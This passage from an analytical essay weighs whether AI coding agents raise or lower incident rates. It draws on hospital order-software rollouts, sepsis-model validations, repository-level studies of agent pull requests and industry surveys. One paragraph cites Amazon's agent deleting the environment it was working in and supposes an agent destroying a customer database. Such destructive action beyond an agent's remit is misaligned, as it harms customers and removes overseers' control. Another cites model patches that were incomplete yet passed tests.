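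The true number of repairs is higher than 217. Anthropic (2026) puts it at 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are only those of the 629 also marked "fixed" in the ledger. Most suspected flaws are also unconfirmed, since outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report.

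A friendly researcher who finds a flaw doesn't make it more dangerous, but the report takes time to deal with. Suppose a maintainer can handle 20 reports a month and receives 20, of which 12 describe real flaws. If an AI search adds 80 reports a month, of which 20 are real, only 32 of the 100 are real. A maintainer who takes them in order of arrival would repair about 6 flaws a month instead of 12. According to VulnCheck, maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed 6 as low-severity flaws, and still had 9 to assess.

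The backlog measures unfinished repair work, not harm. VulnCheck tracks 442 flaws credited to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Agents could also write the repairs, but someone has to check those too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, a security company, asked two models from the first half of 2026 to repair six difficult flaws. The models often fixed only part of the problem or changed how the program behaved, and some of the incomplete repairs passed the tests. The researchers chose hard cases, so the failure rate on routine flaws may be lower.

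### A steady failure rate can hide twice as many failures

At the imaginary firm that doubled its reviewers, 10 defects escape per 1,000 changes both before and after it adopts the agent, but the monthly total rises from 10 to 20. He and colleagues found a milder version of this in their data on reversed changes. For a typical developer at April 2026 levels of AI use, the number of pull requests that reversed an earlier change was 40% higher than it would have been without AI, while the number of all pull requests was 80% higher. The share that were reversals therefore fell by about a fifth, even though there were more of them. He and colleagues warn that growing volume dilutes this share, and they had no data on incidents.

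The total number of incidents is the better measure of whether customers are safer, provided the number of customers stays about the same. The failure rate per change is more useful for judging the process that produces each change, although a firm can lower it by splitting the same work into smaller changes. Using both measures helps separate the effect of volume from the effect of worse checks. If changes double, incidents will halve only if the failure rate falls by three quarters. If output really did double at the firms in Tacho's keynote with 50% fewer incidents, they must have considerably improved their checks or the quality of their changes.

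In the conference talk *AI Made Developers 25% More Productive. It Also Tripled Our Incident Rate*, Kalache (2026) gives a similar formula, λ + C × P. C is the rate of change, P is the chance that a change causes a failure, and λ presumably covers incidents that no change caused. If developers make 25% more changes and incidents triple, the extra changes explain little of the increase, and P must have risen to at least 2.4 times its earlier level. The talk's abstract gives no data for the tripling, and 25% more completed tasks need not mean 25% more changes.

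### What the accident model leaves out

The model treats each defect separately, but two changes can be harmless alone and cause a failure together. A set of 1,000 changes contains about 500,000 pairs, and a set of 2,000 contains about 2 million. If every pair had the same small chance of a harmful interaction, doubling the number of changes would quadruple these failures. Most changes affect unrelated parts of a system, so the real increase would usually be smaller, but these failures could still grow faster than the number of changes.

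The model also counts only harm from new changes. An agent can prevent other incidents by repairing old defects or updating insecure software. A firm with many old faults might therefore become safer with an agent even though more new defects escape.

The most serious omission is rare disasters, particularly those caused by actions that bypass review, as when Amazon's agent deleted the environment it was working in. Suppose each of the imaginary firm's changes carries a 1 in 100,000 risk that the agent does something 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary escaped defect, such as destroying a customer database. With the agent and the strong test pipeline, the firm makes 24,000 changes a year, so it has about a 21% chance of at least one such disaster each year. In most years it would see only its 60 ordinary escaped defects, half as many as before it adopted the agent, and conclude that it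 had become safer. Averaged over many years, though, the disasters would add as much harm as 240 ordinary defects a year, for a total equivalent to 300, compared with 120 before.

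## What happened when hospitals installed the same ordering software?

The closest historical parallel to identical AI agents affecting safety differently comes from children's hospitals in Pittsburgh, Seattle and Stanford, which all bought software for ordering drugs and tests from the same vendor, Cerner. Researchers at each hospital found that after the software was installed, deaths rose in Pittsburgh, held steady in Seattle and fell at Stanford.

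The software, called computerized physician order entry (CPOE), replaces handwritten orders. A doctor selects the patient on a screen and enters the drug, dose, frequency, and duration. The software checks for problems such as dangerous drug combinations, then sends the order to a nurse and on to the pharmacy. Order entry is part of the more advanced medical records whose effect on hospital costs varied from place to place, but these studies measured deaths and injuries.

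### Pittsburgh's six-day rollout

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced the system throughout the hospital in six days in October 2002, hoping to reduce errors and deaths. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied children transferred from other hospitals for specialized care. Of these children, 39 of 1,394 (2.80%) died in the 13 months before the rollout, and 36 of 548 (6.57%) died in the five months after it. At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died. After Han and colleagues adjusted for other factors that affect a child's risk, the odds of death were still 3.28 times as high as before, with a margin of error from 1.94 to 5.55, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

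The main suspicion is that the software delayed urgent treatment. Joseph Carcillo, a co-author of the study, describes the problem in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). Writing an order by hand took seconds, but an order for a child entering intensive care might now take 10 to 20 clicks. If the child got worse, the doctor sometimes could not enter another order because the system locked the record while the pharmacist was using it. Nurses used to get drugs straight from a dispensing machine near the bedside, but now they had to wait for the order to go through the computer.

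Transferred children may have been especially at risk. In an interview for Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), Christopher Longhurst, the doctor in charge of medical information systems at Stanford's children's hospital, said that Pittsburgh's doctors used to write orders before a transferred child arrived. With the new system, they had to wait until the child was in the building.

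Other causes had less to do with the software. Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005) reports that nurses spent time at the computer instead of with patients, and that the hospital had centralized its pharmacy. Each staff member had received one three-hour training session. Before the rollout, patients generally got antibiotics and other drugs within the recommended time, but afterwards fewer than half got critical antibiotics and infusions to support their circulation on time. This drop is the best evidence that delay mattered, because late treatment could plausibly kill children, but it doesn't show how much of the delay came from the software and how much from the reorganized pharmacy.

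Harmful drug effects fell at the hospital even as deaths rose. In the accident model's terms, the software may well have raised the catch rate for faulty orders. But a correct order that arrives too late isn't a defect, so the model would leave out the harm from the delay. A hospital that tracked only drug errors would have judged the system a success.

### What Seattle did differently

Before Seattle's children's hospital installed the system in 2003, its leaders discussed the problems with their counterparts in Pittsburgh. They then made several changes, which Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) describe in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*. To speed up ordering, they used standard order sets, which are ready-made lists of the orders required for a common condition. They kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency and stressed that doctors and nurses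 should keep talking face to face. Each change addressed something that had apparently gone wrong in Pittsburgh.

Del Beccaro and colleagues followed 2,533 patients in the hospital's 20-bed intensive care unit. The death rate was 4.22% in the 13 months before the rollout and 3.46% in the 13 months after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also looked at the first five months alone, to match the length of the Pittsburgh study period, and again found no increase.

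Only 284 of these patients had come from other hospitals, as the children in the Pittsburgh study had. Their death rate fell from 9.6% before (12 of 125 children) to 6.29% after (10 of 159). With so few deaths, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 50%. A rise as large as Pittsburgh's is unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible.

### Fewer deaths at Stanford

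Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford began its project in January 2006, a month after the Pittsburgh study came out, and switched on the system in November 2007. Longhurst told Healthcare Innovation that the hospital had customized Cerner's software extensively and had drawn on the experience of several other children's hospitals. The hospital's board tracked 32 measures of the project's progress, including the time from an urgent order to its result and, because of the Pittsburgh study, deaths.

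Longhurst and colleagues compared 80,063 discharges before the rollout with 17,432 after it. After adjustment, the monthly death rate was 20% lower, equivalent to 36 fewer deaths in 18 months. The margin of error ran from a 0.8% reduction to a 40% reduction, so the data barely rule out no change.

Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford's own account, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), reports that patients got urgent drugs 20% faster after the rollout. Harm from medication did not change significantly, perhaps because it was already rare. If the software did save lives at Stanford, it may have done so by speeding up treatment, whereas in Pittsburgh it seems to have slowed treatment down.

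Pittsburgh's haste may help explain its poor results, but a fast switch does not always end badly. *Finally some good news about CPOE*, in Today's Hospitalist, describes Stanford's rollout as "big-bang" too. Stanford's longer preparation may have mattered more than the speed of the switch.

### How far the three hospitals can be compared

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of rollout | 2002 | 2003 | 2007 |
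| Patients counted | Children transferred from other hospitals | All intensive care patients | All inpatients except obstetric ones |
| Months before and after | 13 and 5 | 13 and 13 | 82 and 18 |
| Death rate before | 2.80% | 4.22% | 1.01% |
| Death rate after | 6.57% | 3.46% | 0.72% |
| Adjusted result | Odds of death 3.28 times as high | No significant change | Death rate 20% lower |

All three studies compare one hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed at about the same time could have affected the result. Pittsburgh's five months after the rollout included the winter, when serious chest infections are more common in children, while the 13 months before it covered every season. The number of children transferred to the hospital barely changed, from about 107 a month before the rollout to 110 after. But the winter patients could have been sicker in ways that the adjustment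 missed, and the study had no similar hospital without the new system to compare over the same winter.

Stanford has the opposite problem, a very long period before the rollout. The midpoint of that period is about four years before the midpoint of the period after the rollout. If deaths had been falling by about 5% a year for unrelated reasons, that alone would produce a 20% difference. The hospital also changed its intensive care staffing, set up rapid response teams and started a residency programme for nurses around the same time. Longhurst stressed that the study had found a correlation, not a cause.

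The software was also not quite identical. Stanford installed it five years after Pittsburgh and had reworked much of it, so a better product could explain some of the improvement.

The length of the follow-up also matters. Longhurst said that the extra deaths in Pittsburgh all occurred in the first three months, and Healthcare Innovation reports that James Levin and colleagues at the hospital worked to find the causes and reversed the effect. If so, Pittsburgh's results worsened before they recovered, much as in a productivity J-curve, but the temporary decline involved children's deaths. Seattle and Stanford seem to have avoided this decline, which suggests that good preparation can prevent it.

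In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), seven specialists in ordering systems reviewed the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies. They judged the two "almost non-comparable" because the studies and the rollouts differed so much, so they saw no contradiction between them. Drawing on wider experience, they also argued that results often depend more on the organization than on the particular technology. The two studies can't be strong evidence for that view, since they can hardly be compared. The specialists themselves warned against drawing general conclusions from one failure or a few successes.

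Seattle's result fits the idea that hospitals needed the precautions to install the software safely. But nobody installed the system in Seattle without them, so deaths might have held steady anyway. Nobody tested the precautions one at a time, either. Another study, *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, found no change in deaths among 1,291 children in intensive care, and it also gave some of the credit to careful preparation and to tailoring the system to each unit. People who succeed tend to credit their own preparations, so their explanations are weaker evidence than the death rates.

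### Fewer drug injuries, but not always fewer deaths

Ordering software seems to prevent drug injuries in general. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014) pooled six studies of injuries caused by mistakes in prescribing or giving drugs. Hospitals had about half as many of these injuries with ordering software as with paper orders (ratio 0.47, margin of error 0.31 to 0.71). Medication errors fell by a similar amount across 16 studies. Most of the studies were simple before-and-after comparisons, and the review excluded studies of children.

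This result is consistent with the one in Pittsburgh, where drug injuries also fell. A count of drug injuries would not include deaths from slow treatment.

Nuckols and colleagues also looked for reasons some hospitals cut errors more than others. They found no significant difference between commercial and homegrown systems, or between systems with simple and sophisticated warnings. They could not test the effect of preparation, which Seattle and Stanford had credited, because few of the studies described how hospitals had prepared.

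Hospitals that started with more errors had larger reductions, which is hard to reconcile with Tacho's claim that technology multiplies whatever is already there. Some of this pattern could be due to chance, though, because a hospital whose error count happened to be high in the first period would probably see it fall in the second, whatever software it installed.

The effect can also differ within one organization. *Impact of computerized provider order entry (CPOE) on length of stay* (Lyons, Sward and colleagues, 2017) covers 104,153 adult admissions at an academic medical centre, half before the rollout and half after. Death rates fell on most general wards and rose in intensive care. Lyons and colleagues suggest that the standard order sets suited routine patients but not the complicated ones in intensive care. Carcillo had similarly guessed that Pittsburgh's system worked well on ordinary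 wards but not for patients who needed many drugs quickly.

Lyons and colleagues estimate that overall deaths fell by one to three per 1,000 admissions, depending on the statistical model. That fall depends heavily on the adjustments. They report unadjusted death rates of 1.78% before the software was installed and 1.75% after, but their own counts (833 deaths in 49,683 admissions before, 955 in 54,470 after) give 1.68% and 1.75%, a slight rise. They also had no good measure of how ill the patients were, so a change in which patients went to intensive care could explain the difference between the wards.

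Deaths also rose in the three months before the rollout. Lyons and colleagues wonder whether training and other preparations had taken nurses away from patients. If so, preparation can itself cause harm, and a study that counts deaths only after the software goes live would miss that harm.

### The same sepsis model at different hospitals

Hospitals now use AI models that predict which patients will get worse. Many hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the company that sells the most widely used medical records system in the United States. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 0 to 100. Researchers have measured how well it predicts sepsis, but better predictions do not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

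In 2023, Patrick Lyons (not the Lyons of the ward study) and colleagues examined the first version at nine hospitals in one network. Its performance varied with how complicated the patients' illnesses were and how common sepsis was. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the results from these hospitals with those of two other studies. It measured accuracy as the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.65, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from its own tests at three sites. Chance explained almost none of the variation between hospitals, but with a combined sample of more than 900,000, even small differences would be distinguishable from chance.

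A newer version is more accurate, but its performance still varies between health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own past patients. Accuracy ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's setting.

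Part of the difference came from how quickly each hospital could draw blood and test it, because the model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, compared with about 10% at Emory. The model had no reliable score for these cases beforehand. A fast laboratory therefore makes the model more useful.

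The patients probably mattered too. The model did worse at the two purely specialist referral centres, where patients had more complicated illnesses and sepsis tended to start later. A hospital can be as well run as others and still get less from the same AI because its work is harder. The same could be true of software firms, so a firm may have managed an agent well even if its results worsened after adopting it.

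### Which hospitals test their models

A hospital must test a model locally to find out how well it works for its own patients. In 2023, 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive's summary of a study by Nong and colleagues. Hospitals with high profit margins, those in larger health systems and those that built their own models were more likely to test.

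Testing became more thorough the following year. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, 57% had tested all or most for bias, and 58% kept checking all or most after launch. For each kind of check, 15% to 21% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had done it. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test for accuracy and bias.

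Hospitals that test their AI more may adopt new AI later. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but counted hospitals slightly differently. About 47% did all three kinds of check on most or all of their predictive models, and 33% did none of them that consistently. Among hospitals that were using generative AI or planned to within a year, those that did all three were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those that did only one. Everson and colleagues suggest that the careful hospitals wanted more evidence before using generative AI.

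The share of hospitals with generative AI built into their records system rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). If separate tools are included, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, most often to write up notes from conversations with patients. None of these surveys measured harm, so they can't show whether hospitals that test their models are safer.

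### From ordering software to agents

With order entry software, a doctor started every order, and a nurse and a pharmacist handled it before the drug reached a patient. The software could delay or rearrange their work, but it couldn't prescribe anything itself. An AI agent proposes changes of its own, in large numbers, and with enough permissions it can carry them out before anyone looks. The hospital studies are therefore no basis for estimating how often an agent will introduce a defect or do something as destructive as deleting a live environment. The main danger is also different, because order entry apparently did harm by slowing people down, whereas an agent can produce more work than they have time to check.

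Delay could still become a problem if a firm adds safeguards to control its agents. Amazon's rule that a senior engineer must approve AI-assisted changes may stop some faults, but it could also hold up an urgent repair when no senior engineer is available. If an outage cost a firm $2,000 a minute and the extra approval took 20 minutes, each delay would cost $40,000, offsetting whatever the rule saves by that amount. Firms could adapt Seattle's emergency route for drugs by letting engineers reverse a bad release at once and reviewing the decision afterwards.

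Firms, like hospitals, have reason to run their own tests rather than rely on another's results. The right alarm setting for the sepsis model differed between hospitals even after each had tuned it, and there is no obvious reason to expect an agent to do equally well on every firm's code. A firm also needs to measure outages as well as its catch rate, because the catch rate could improve while customers suffer longer outages, just as Pittsburgh's drug injuries fell while deaths rose.

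The Seattle hospital's leaders learned about Pittsburgh's problems by talking to the leaders there, more than two years before the study came out. Firms that use agents could share their experience in the same way, but they would have to do it quickly, because developers release new versions of agents far more often than hospitals replace their ordering software.

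## How much of the difference comes from the organization and how much from the agent?

The hospital studies could not fully separate the software's effect from the hospital's. Software projects make this separation easier, because the same few agents submit pull requests to thousands of repositories, each holding a project's code and the history of changes to it. If one agent's changes fare very differently in different repositories, the cause must lie at least partly outside the agent.

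### Splitting the variation

Suppose an agent submits three pull requests to each of two repositories. The first repository takes 1, 2 and 4 hours to merge or reject them, and the second takes 16, 32 and 64 hours. Such waits can range from minutes to weeks, so researchers usually compare them by ratio. One way is to count how many times one hour must be doubled to reach each wait. On that scale, the first repository's waits are 0, 1 and 2, the second's are 4, 5 and 6, and the overall average is 3.

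The average waits in the two repositories are 1 and 5. Each is 2 away from the overall average of 3, so the between-repository variance is 2², or 4. Within each repository, the waits are 1, 0 and 1 away from that repository's average, so the within-repository variance is (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.67. Differences between repositories therefore account for 4 ÷ 4.67, or 86%, of the total variance.

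Now suppose the first repository takes 15 minutes, 2 hours and 16 hours, and the second takes 4 hours, 32 hours and 256 hours. The typical waits are still 2 and 32 hours, but the within-repository variance rises to 6, so the between-repository share falls to 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. The second repository is still much slower on average, but its shortest wait (4 hours) is shorter than the first's longest (16 hours).

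A multilevel model makes this split for hundreds of repositories at once. It also allows for measured factors such as the size of each change, and corrects for chance differences between small groups:

outcome = overall average + effects of measured factors + u + ε

Here u is how far a repository lies from what the measured factors predict, and ε is how far one pull request lies from the others in its repository. If u has variance τ² and ε has variance σ², then

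between-repository share = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation. It can be high because repositories differ a lot or because pull requests within each one differ little, so anyone comparing two groups should look at both variances.

### Agents' changes depend more on the repository than people's do

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, applied such a model to 25,841 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to 392 public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. The main outcome was how long a pull request waited before a person or an automated rule merged or closed it. About 39% of the variation in waiting time lay between repositories (margin of error 24% to 52%), after allowing for the agent, the size and type of the change, and the repository's popularity, programming language, activity, size and age.

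Without those adjustments, the share was about half, so part of the repository's apparent effect comes from which agents it uses and what they work on. The size and age of the repository explained less than 1% of the remaining differences. This does not support Houck's suggestion that the age of a firm's code explains part of the spread in results, although Houck was discussing failure rates, not waiting times.

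Russo then compared agents with people in 280 repositories. The variance in waiting times between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's, with an uncertainty range of 1.41 to 2.18. When waits run to several hours, an agent's pull request waits about 2.8 times as long as usual in a repository one standard deviation slower than average, and a person's waits about 2.2 times as long. Rejection rates also varied more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for people's. Russo detected no such difference in the number of comments or rounds of review.

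This would happen if agents magnified existing differences between projects, but there are other explanations. Russo fitted separate models for agents and people, so the ratio doesn't show whether the repositories that are slow for people are also slow for agents. Agents could have created new differences, for instance because some projects merge their work automatically while others distrust it. The size of pull requests, which is set before review begins, showed a similar pattern, so part of the gap may come from the tasks people give agents in each project.

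Waiting times and rejection rates don't measure accidents, because a project can be slow due to careful review or an absent maintainer, and fast due to good tests or no checks at all. Another of Russo's measures is closer to the catch rate. Projects merged 9.6% of agents' pull requests within two minutes and without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. Only automated tests, or a check before submission, could have stopped a defect in these. The records don't show how often anyone checked before submitting, but project owners or members launched at least 43.8% of the agents' pull requests, and some of them may have read the agent's work first.

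Differences between repositories also accounted for 78% of the variation in whether an agent's pull request drew any review or comment. Russo calculated this figure on a different scale from the 39% for waiting times, so the two aren't comparable, and it includes comments from bots. Still, it suggests that an agent can get close attention in one project and almost none in another.

The repository and the agent are hard to separate in this study because 285 of the 392 repositories received pull requests from only one of the five agents. The model accounts for each agent's average performance, but not for how well an agent suits a particular project. The between-repository share was 47% in repositories with one agent and 21% in the 107 with several, though the margins of error overlap slightly. A repository is also not the same as an organization, since one firm may have hundreds and many public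 projects belong to no firm.

### Some agents' changes got reversed more often

There is evidence that agents differ too, on an outcome closer to harm. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from the same five agents and from people, and checked each merged change for signs that developers had reversed it within 90 days.

| Who made the change | Share of pull requests merged | Merged changes followed | Reversed within 90 days |
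|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 76% | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Developers reversed Codex's changes at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate. The rates for the other three agents did not differ from the human rate by more than chance could explain. At these rates, a firm that merged 1,000 changes a month would reverse 61 if it used Codex and 145 if it used Devin. Two firms with equally good checks could therefore get quite different results just by buying different products.

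Projects merged more of Codex's pull requests than any other agent's, so a strict filter before merging doesn't explain its low rate. But people choose which agent to use for each job. If they gave Codex small, well-defined jobs and Devin harder ones, the table would look much the same even if the two agents were equally good. Claude Code's typical pull request was about eight times as long as Codex's, which suggests people did use the agents for different kinds of work.

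The repositories also differed. All the human pull requests came from 810 repositories, which supplied only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests. So at least 8,000 of the merged Codex changes must have come from projects with no human changes in the comparison. If those projects rarely reverse any changes, that would lower Codex's reversal rate regardless of the quality of its work.

Kraishan's margins of error may also be too narrow, since changes in the same repository tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose each repository supplied 20 changes to a group, and the outcomes of any two of them had a correlation of 0.1. The margins would then be √(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 1.7, times as wide. Chance could then explain Devin's higher rate but not Codex's lower rate.

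The count of reversals is also rough. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and searched later edits to that file for descriptions that read like a reversal. This misses faults that developers repaired without calling the repair a reversal. It could also count the reversal of somebody else's change to the same file, which would make agents that work on frequently edited files look worse.

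Both studies end in July 2025, and developers have since replaced the agents in them with much more capable ones, so the ranking of the five products is out of date. The studies still show that both the agent and the repository have to be considered. Kraishan compares agents and Russo compares repositories, but neither comparison fully separates the effects of the two, and neither study gives the share of incidents that comes from each.

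### What a survey can show about amplification

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) did much to popularize the idea that AI amplifies an organization's existing strengths and weaknesses. In its survey, which ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025, people who had adopted AI more fully reported that their teams delivered more software but had less stable releases. DORA measured instability by the change failure rate and the share of deployments that were unplanned work after an incident.

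In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. A year later, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with higher instability. Harvey told TechTarget it was no surprise that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

DORA found no sign that instability did less damage where people used AI more. Unstable releases still went with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing some people's argument that extra instability doesn't matter if AI helps teams repair faults quickly.

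The survey is cross-sectional, meaning it collected everyone's answers at one time. It can show how common something is and which things occur together across many kinds of organization, but not which came first. Suppose one firm has always had a failure rate of 8% because it releases experimental features, and another has always had a rate of 4%. If the firm with the higher rate adopts AI first, a survey will link AI to twice the failure rate even if AI changed nothing at either firm. DORA adjusted for differences in people's circumstances, but could do so only for those it had measured. Comparing the 2024 and 2025 surveys helps only a little, because the results may have changed along with the tools, the questions and the people who answered.

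The answers are also people's own estimates. DORA cites an experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, though the developers thought they had been 20% faster. DORA's measure of adoption combines how often people turn to AI, how much they rely on it and how much they trust its output, so enthusiasts score higher. Their enthusiasm might explain why they reported better code, but it is less likely to explain why they also reported less stable releases.

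Amplification means that the organization is a moderator, a factor that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. Testing for it requires comparing AI's effect at strong and weak organizations, so even a reliable link between AI and instability would not establish it. DORA looked for moderators and names seven practices that strengthen AI's benefits, but a practice that helps a firm make more money from AI doesn't necessarily reduce its incidents. The survey also provides little evidence about agents, since 61% of respondents had never used AI in a largely unsupervised mode.

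Writers sometimes credit DORA with findings from a different kind of data. For example, Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026* attributes to DORA the finding that developers who use AI daily merge 98% more pull requests. That figure and the equally popular claim that reviews take 91% longer both come from Faros. Faros' *AI Coding Tools Took Off. Engineering Performance Didn’t* describes the source as records from the work systems of 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams, so the data don't depend on anyone's memory.

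The Faros figures also changed a great deal between reports. According to Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which includes newer data, merged pull requests per developer rose 98% in the 2025 dataset and 16.2% in the 2026 one, while review time rose 91% in the first and 441% in the second. Faros attributes a similar swing in pull request size to a different mix of companies. Neither set is therefore a safe forecast for any one firm.

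Faros and DORA also disagree about amplification. Faros found no evidence that organizations with strong engineering before AI escaped the decline in quality. It suggests that surveys record how developers feel, while its own data record what their systems produce. That may explain the disagreement, but the two also studied different organizations.

### Firms with better controls may report more failures

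Records from work systems are also biased, because they include only the failures that someone noticed. A survey commissioned by Sinch (2026), which sells the messaging and calling systems that AI customer-service agents run on, suggests how much this could matter. It covered 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. Of the firms that had deployed an AI agent to deal with customers, 74% had shut down or withdrawn one because of what the survey called a governance failure, most often a leak of personal data. Among firms that described their controls as fully mature, 81% had done so.

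This is the opposite of what we would expect if controls prevent failures. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) attributes it to better monitoring, which lets firms with mature controls discover problems that others miss. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, told ITPro that the most advanced firms were "seeing failures sooner" (*AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*).

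A safer firm can report more failures than a careless one because it notices more of them. Suppose a careful firm's agent makes 20 serious mistakes in a year and the firm notices 18, while a careless firm's agent makes 40 and the firm notices 12. The careful firm has half as many failures but would report 50% more. A firm that promptly withdraws a faulty agent may also protect customers better than one that leaves it running.

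But the survey did not measure how many failures firms missed, so this explanation remains a guess. Another possible explanation is that firms with mature controls use their agents more. The survey asked whether a firm had ever withdrawn an agent, which is more likely the longer a firm has used agents and the more of them it has. If withdrawals happen at a steady rate, only about 23% more use than average would raise a group's share from 74% to 81%. Sinch reports that firms with more mature controls were also further along in deployment, at least in financial services.

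Reported withdrawal rates also vary with the respondent's role. In Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 77% of technical leaders reported a withdrawal, compared with 69% of business leaders. This 8-point difference is larger than the 7-point gap between the average firm and firms with fully mature controls. If technical leaders answered more often for firms with mature controls, that could account for part of the 7-point gap.

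How readily a firm withdraws an agent may depend on where it operates. The share that withdrew an agent was 90% in France and 63% in North America, and Sinch attributes part of the French figure to enforcement by the country's privacy regulator. A strict regulator can make firms withdraw agents that would have stayed in service elsewhere, so a higher share does not necessarily mean the agents behaved worse.

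Sinch sells communications systems, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that a firm's satisfaction with its communications systems predicts success with AI better than anything else the survey measured. The evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between that satisfaction and confidence in deploying AI. But confidence is a poor measure of success, because 75% of confident firms in the same survey had withdrawn an agent, practically the same as the average.

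### A study that could separate the causes

To separate the organization's effect from the agent's, researchers would need to give every firm the same agent, with the same version, tools and permissions throughout. They would record each firm's controls, such as its test coverage and how quickly it can reverse a release, before anyone used the agent, so that nobody could label a firm "healthy" after seeing its results.

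Suppose 200 firms take part, half with strong controls and half with weak ones. Within each half, researchers draw lots to decide which firms start using the agent in January and which wait until July. In this staggered rollout, the firms still waiting show what would have happened without the agent. Drawing lots keeps the best-run firms from all starting first.

Incidents would have to be counted the same way at every firm. An outside service could test each firm's system every minute, for example by placing a trial order, and log failures using a single definition. A panel that didn't know which firms had the agent could judge how serious the other incidents were. A firm with good monitoring would then not look worse just because it noticed more incidents.

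The results might look like this:

| Average incidents per firm | July to December, before the agent | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Weak controls, using the agent from January | 5 | 9 |
| Weak controls, still waiting | 5 | 6 |
| Strong controls, using the agent from January | 5 | 4.5 |
| Strong controls, still waiting | 5 | 6 |

Incidents rose by 20% at the firms without the agent, perhaps because those firms gained customers. The difference-in-differences method removes this trend by comparing the change among adopters with the change among similar non-adopters. At firms with weak controls, incidents rose to 1.8 times their earlier level with the agent and 1.2 times without it, so the agent raised them by 50% (1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5). At firms with strong controls, incidents fell to 0.9 times their earlier level with the agent, so the agent lowered them by 25% (0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 0.75).

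The agent's effect on incidents is thus twice as large at the weaker firms. If incidents arrive at random, the margin of error from chance alone, with 50 firms in each row, would run from roughly 1.4 to 2.8 for this ratio. The study could therefore detect a difference as large as the one Tacho described, but might miss one of 20%.

Choosing start dates at random lets researchers measure the agent's effect in each group. They still couldn't conclude that the controls caused the difference between groups, because firms with strong controls may also have better engineers or easier work. To test that, they would also have to choose at random which of the weaker firms get help building better tests before the agent arrives. They could then compare firms with and without the agent, and with and without the better tests, which are the four combinations needed to tell whether the two are complements.

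The design could also measure how much depends on the choice of agent if each firm assigned tasks at random among several agents. The agent would matter most if one agent caused fewer failures at every firm, and the organization would matter most if all the agents did badly at the same firms. If the best agent varied from firm to firm, the match between agent and firm would be important, and ranking agents or firms separately would not help much.

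The main practical difficulty is time. Few firms would want to keep the same version of an agent for six months while competitors switched to better ones. Yet six months may be too short, because a J-curve would make the first results look worse than the later ones. The comparison with firms that have no agent also ends when the waiting firms start in July, so to study the second year, researchers would need to persuade some firms to wait much longer.

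Russo proposes a cheaper study that answers a narrower question. Firms would run an agent in their own repository for a few weeks and compare how long its pull requests and people's pull requests take to resolve. Researchers would then check whether these early results predict later reversals and rework better than the agent's benchmark scores and past record do. Firms would learn whether a short trial on their own code is worth running, but not why an agent does well in one place and badly in another.

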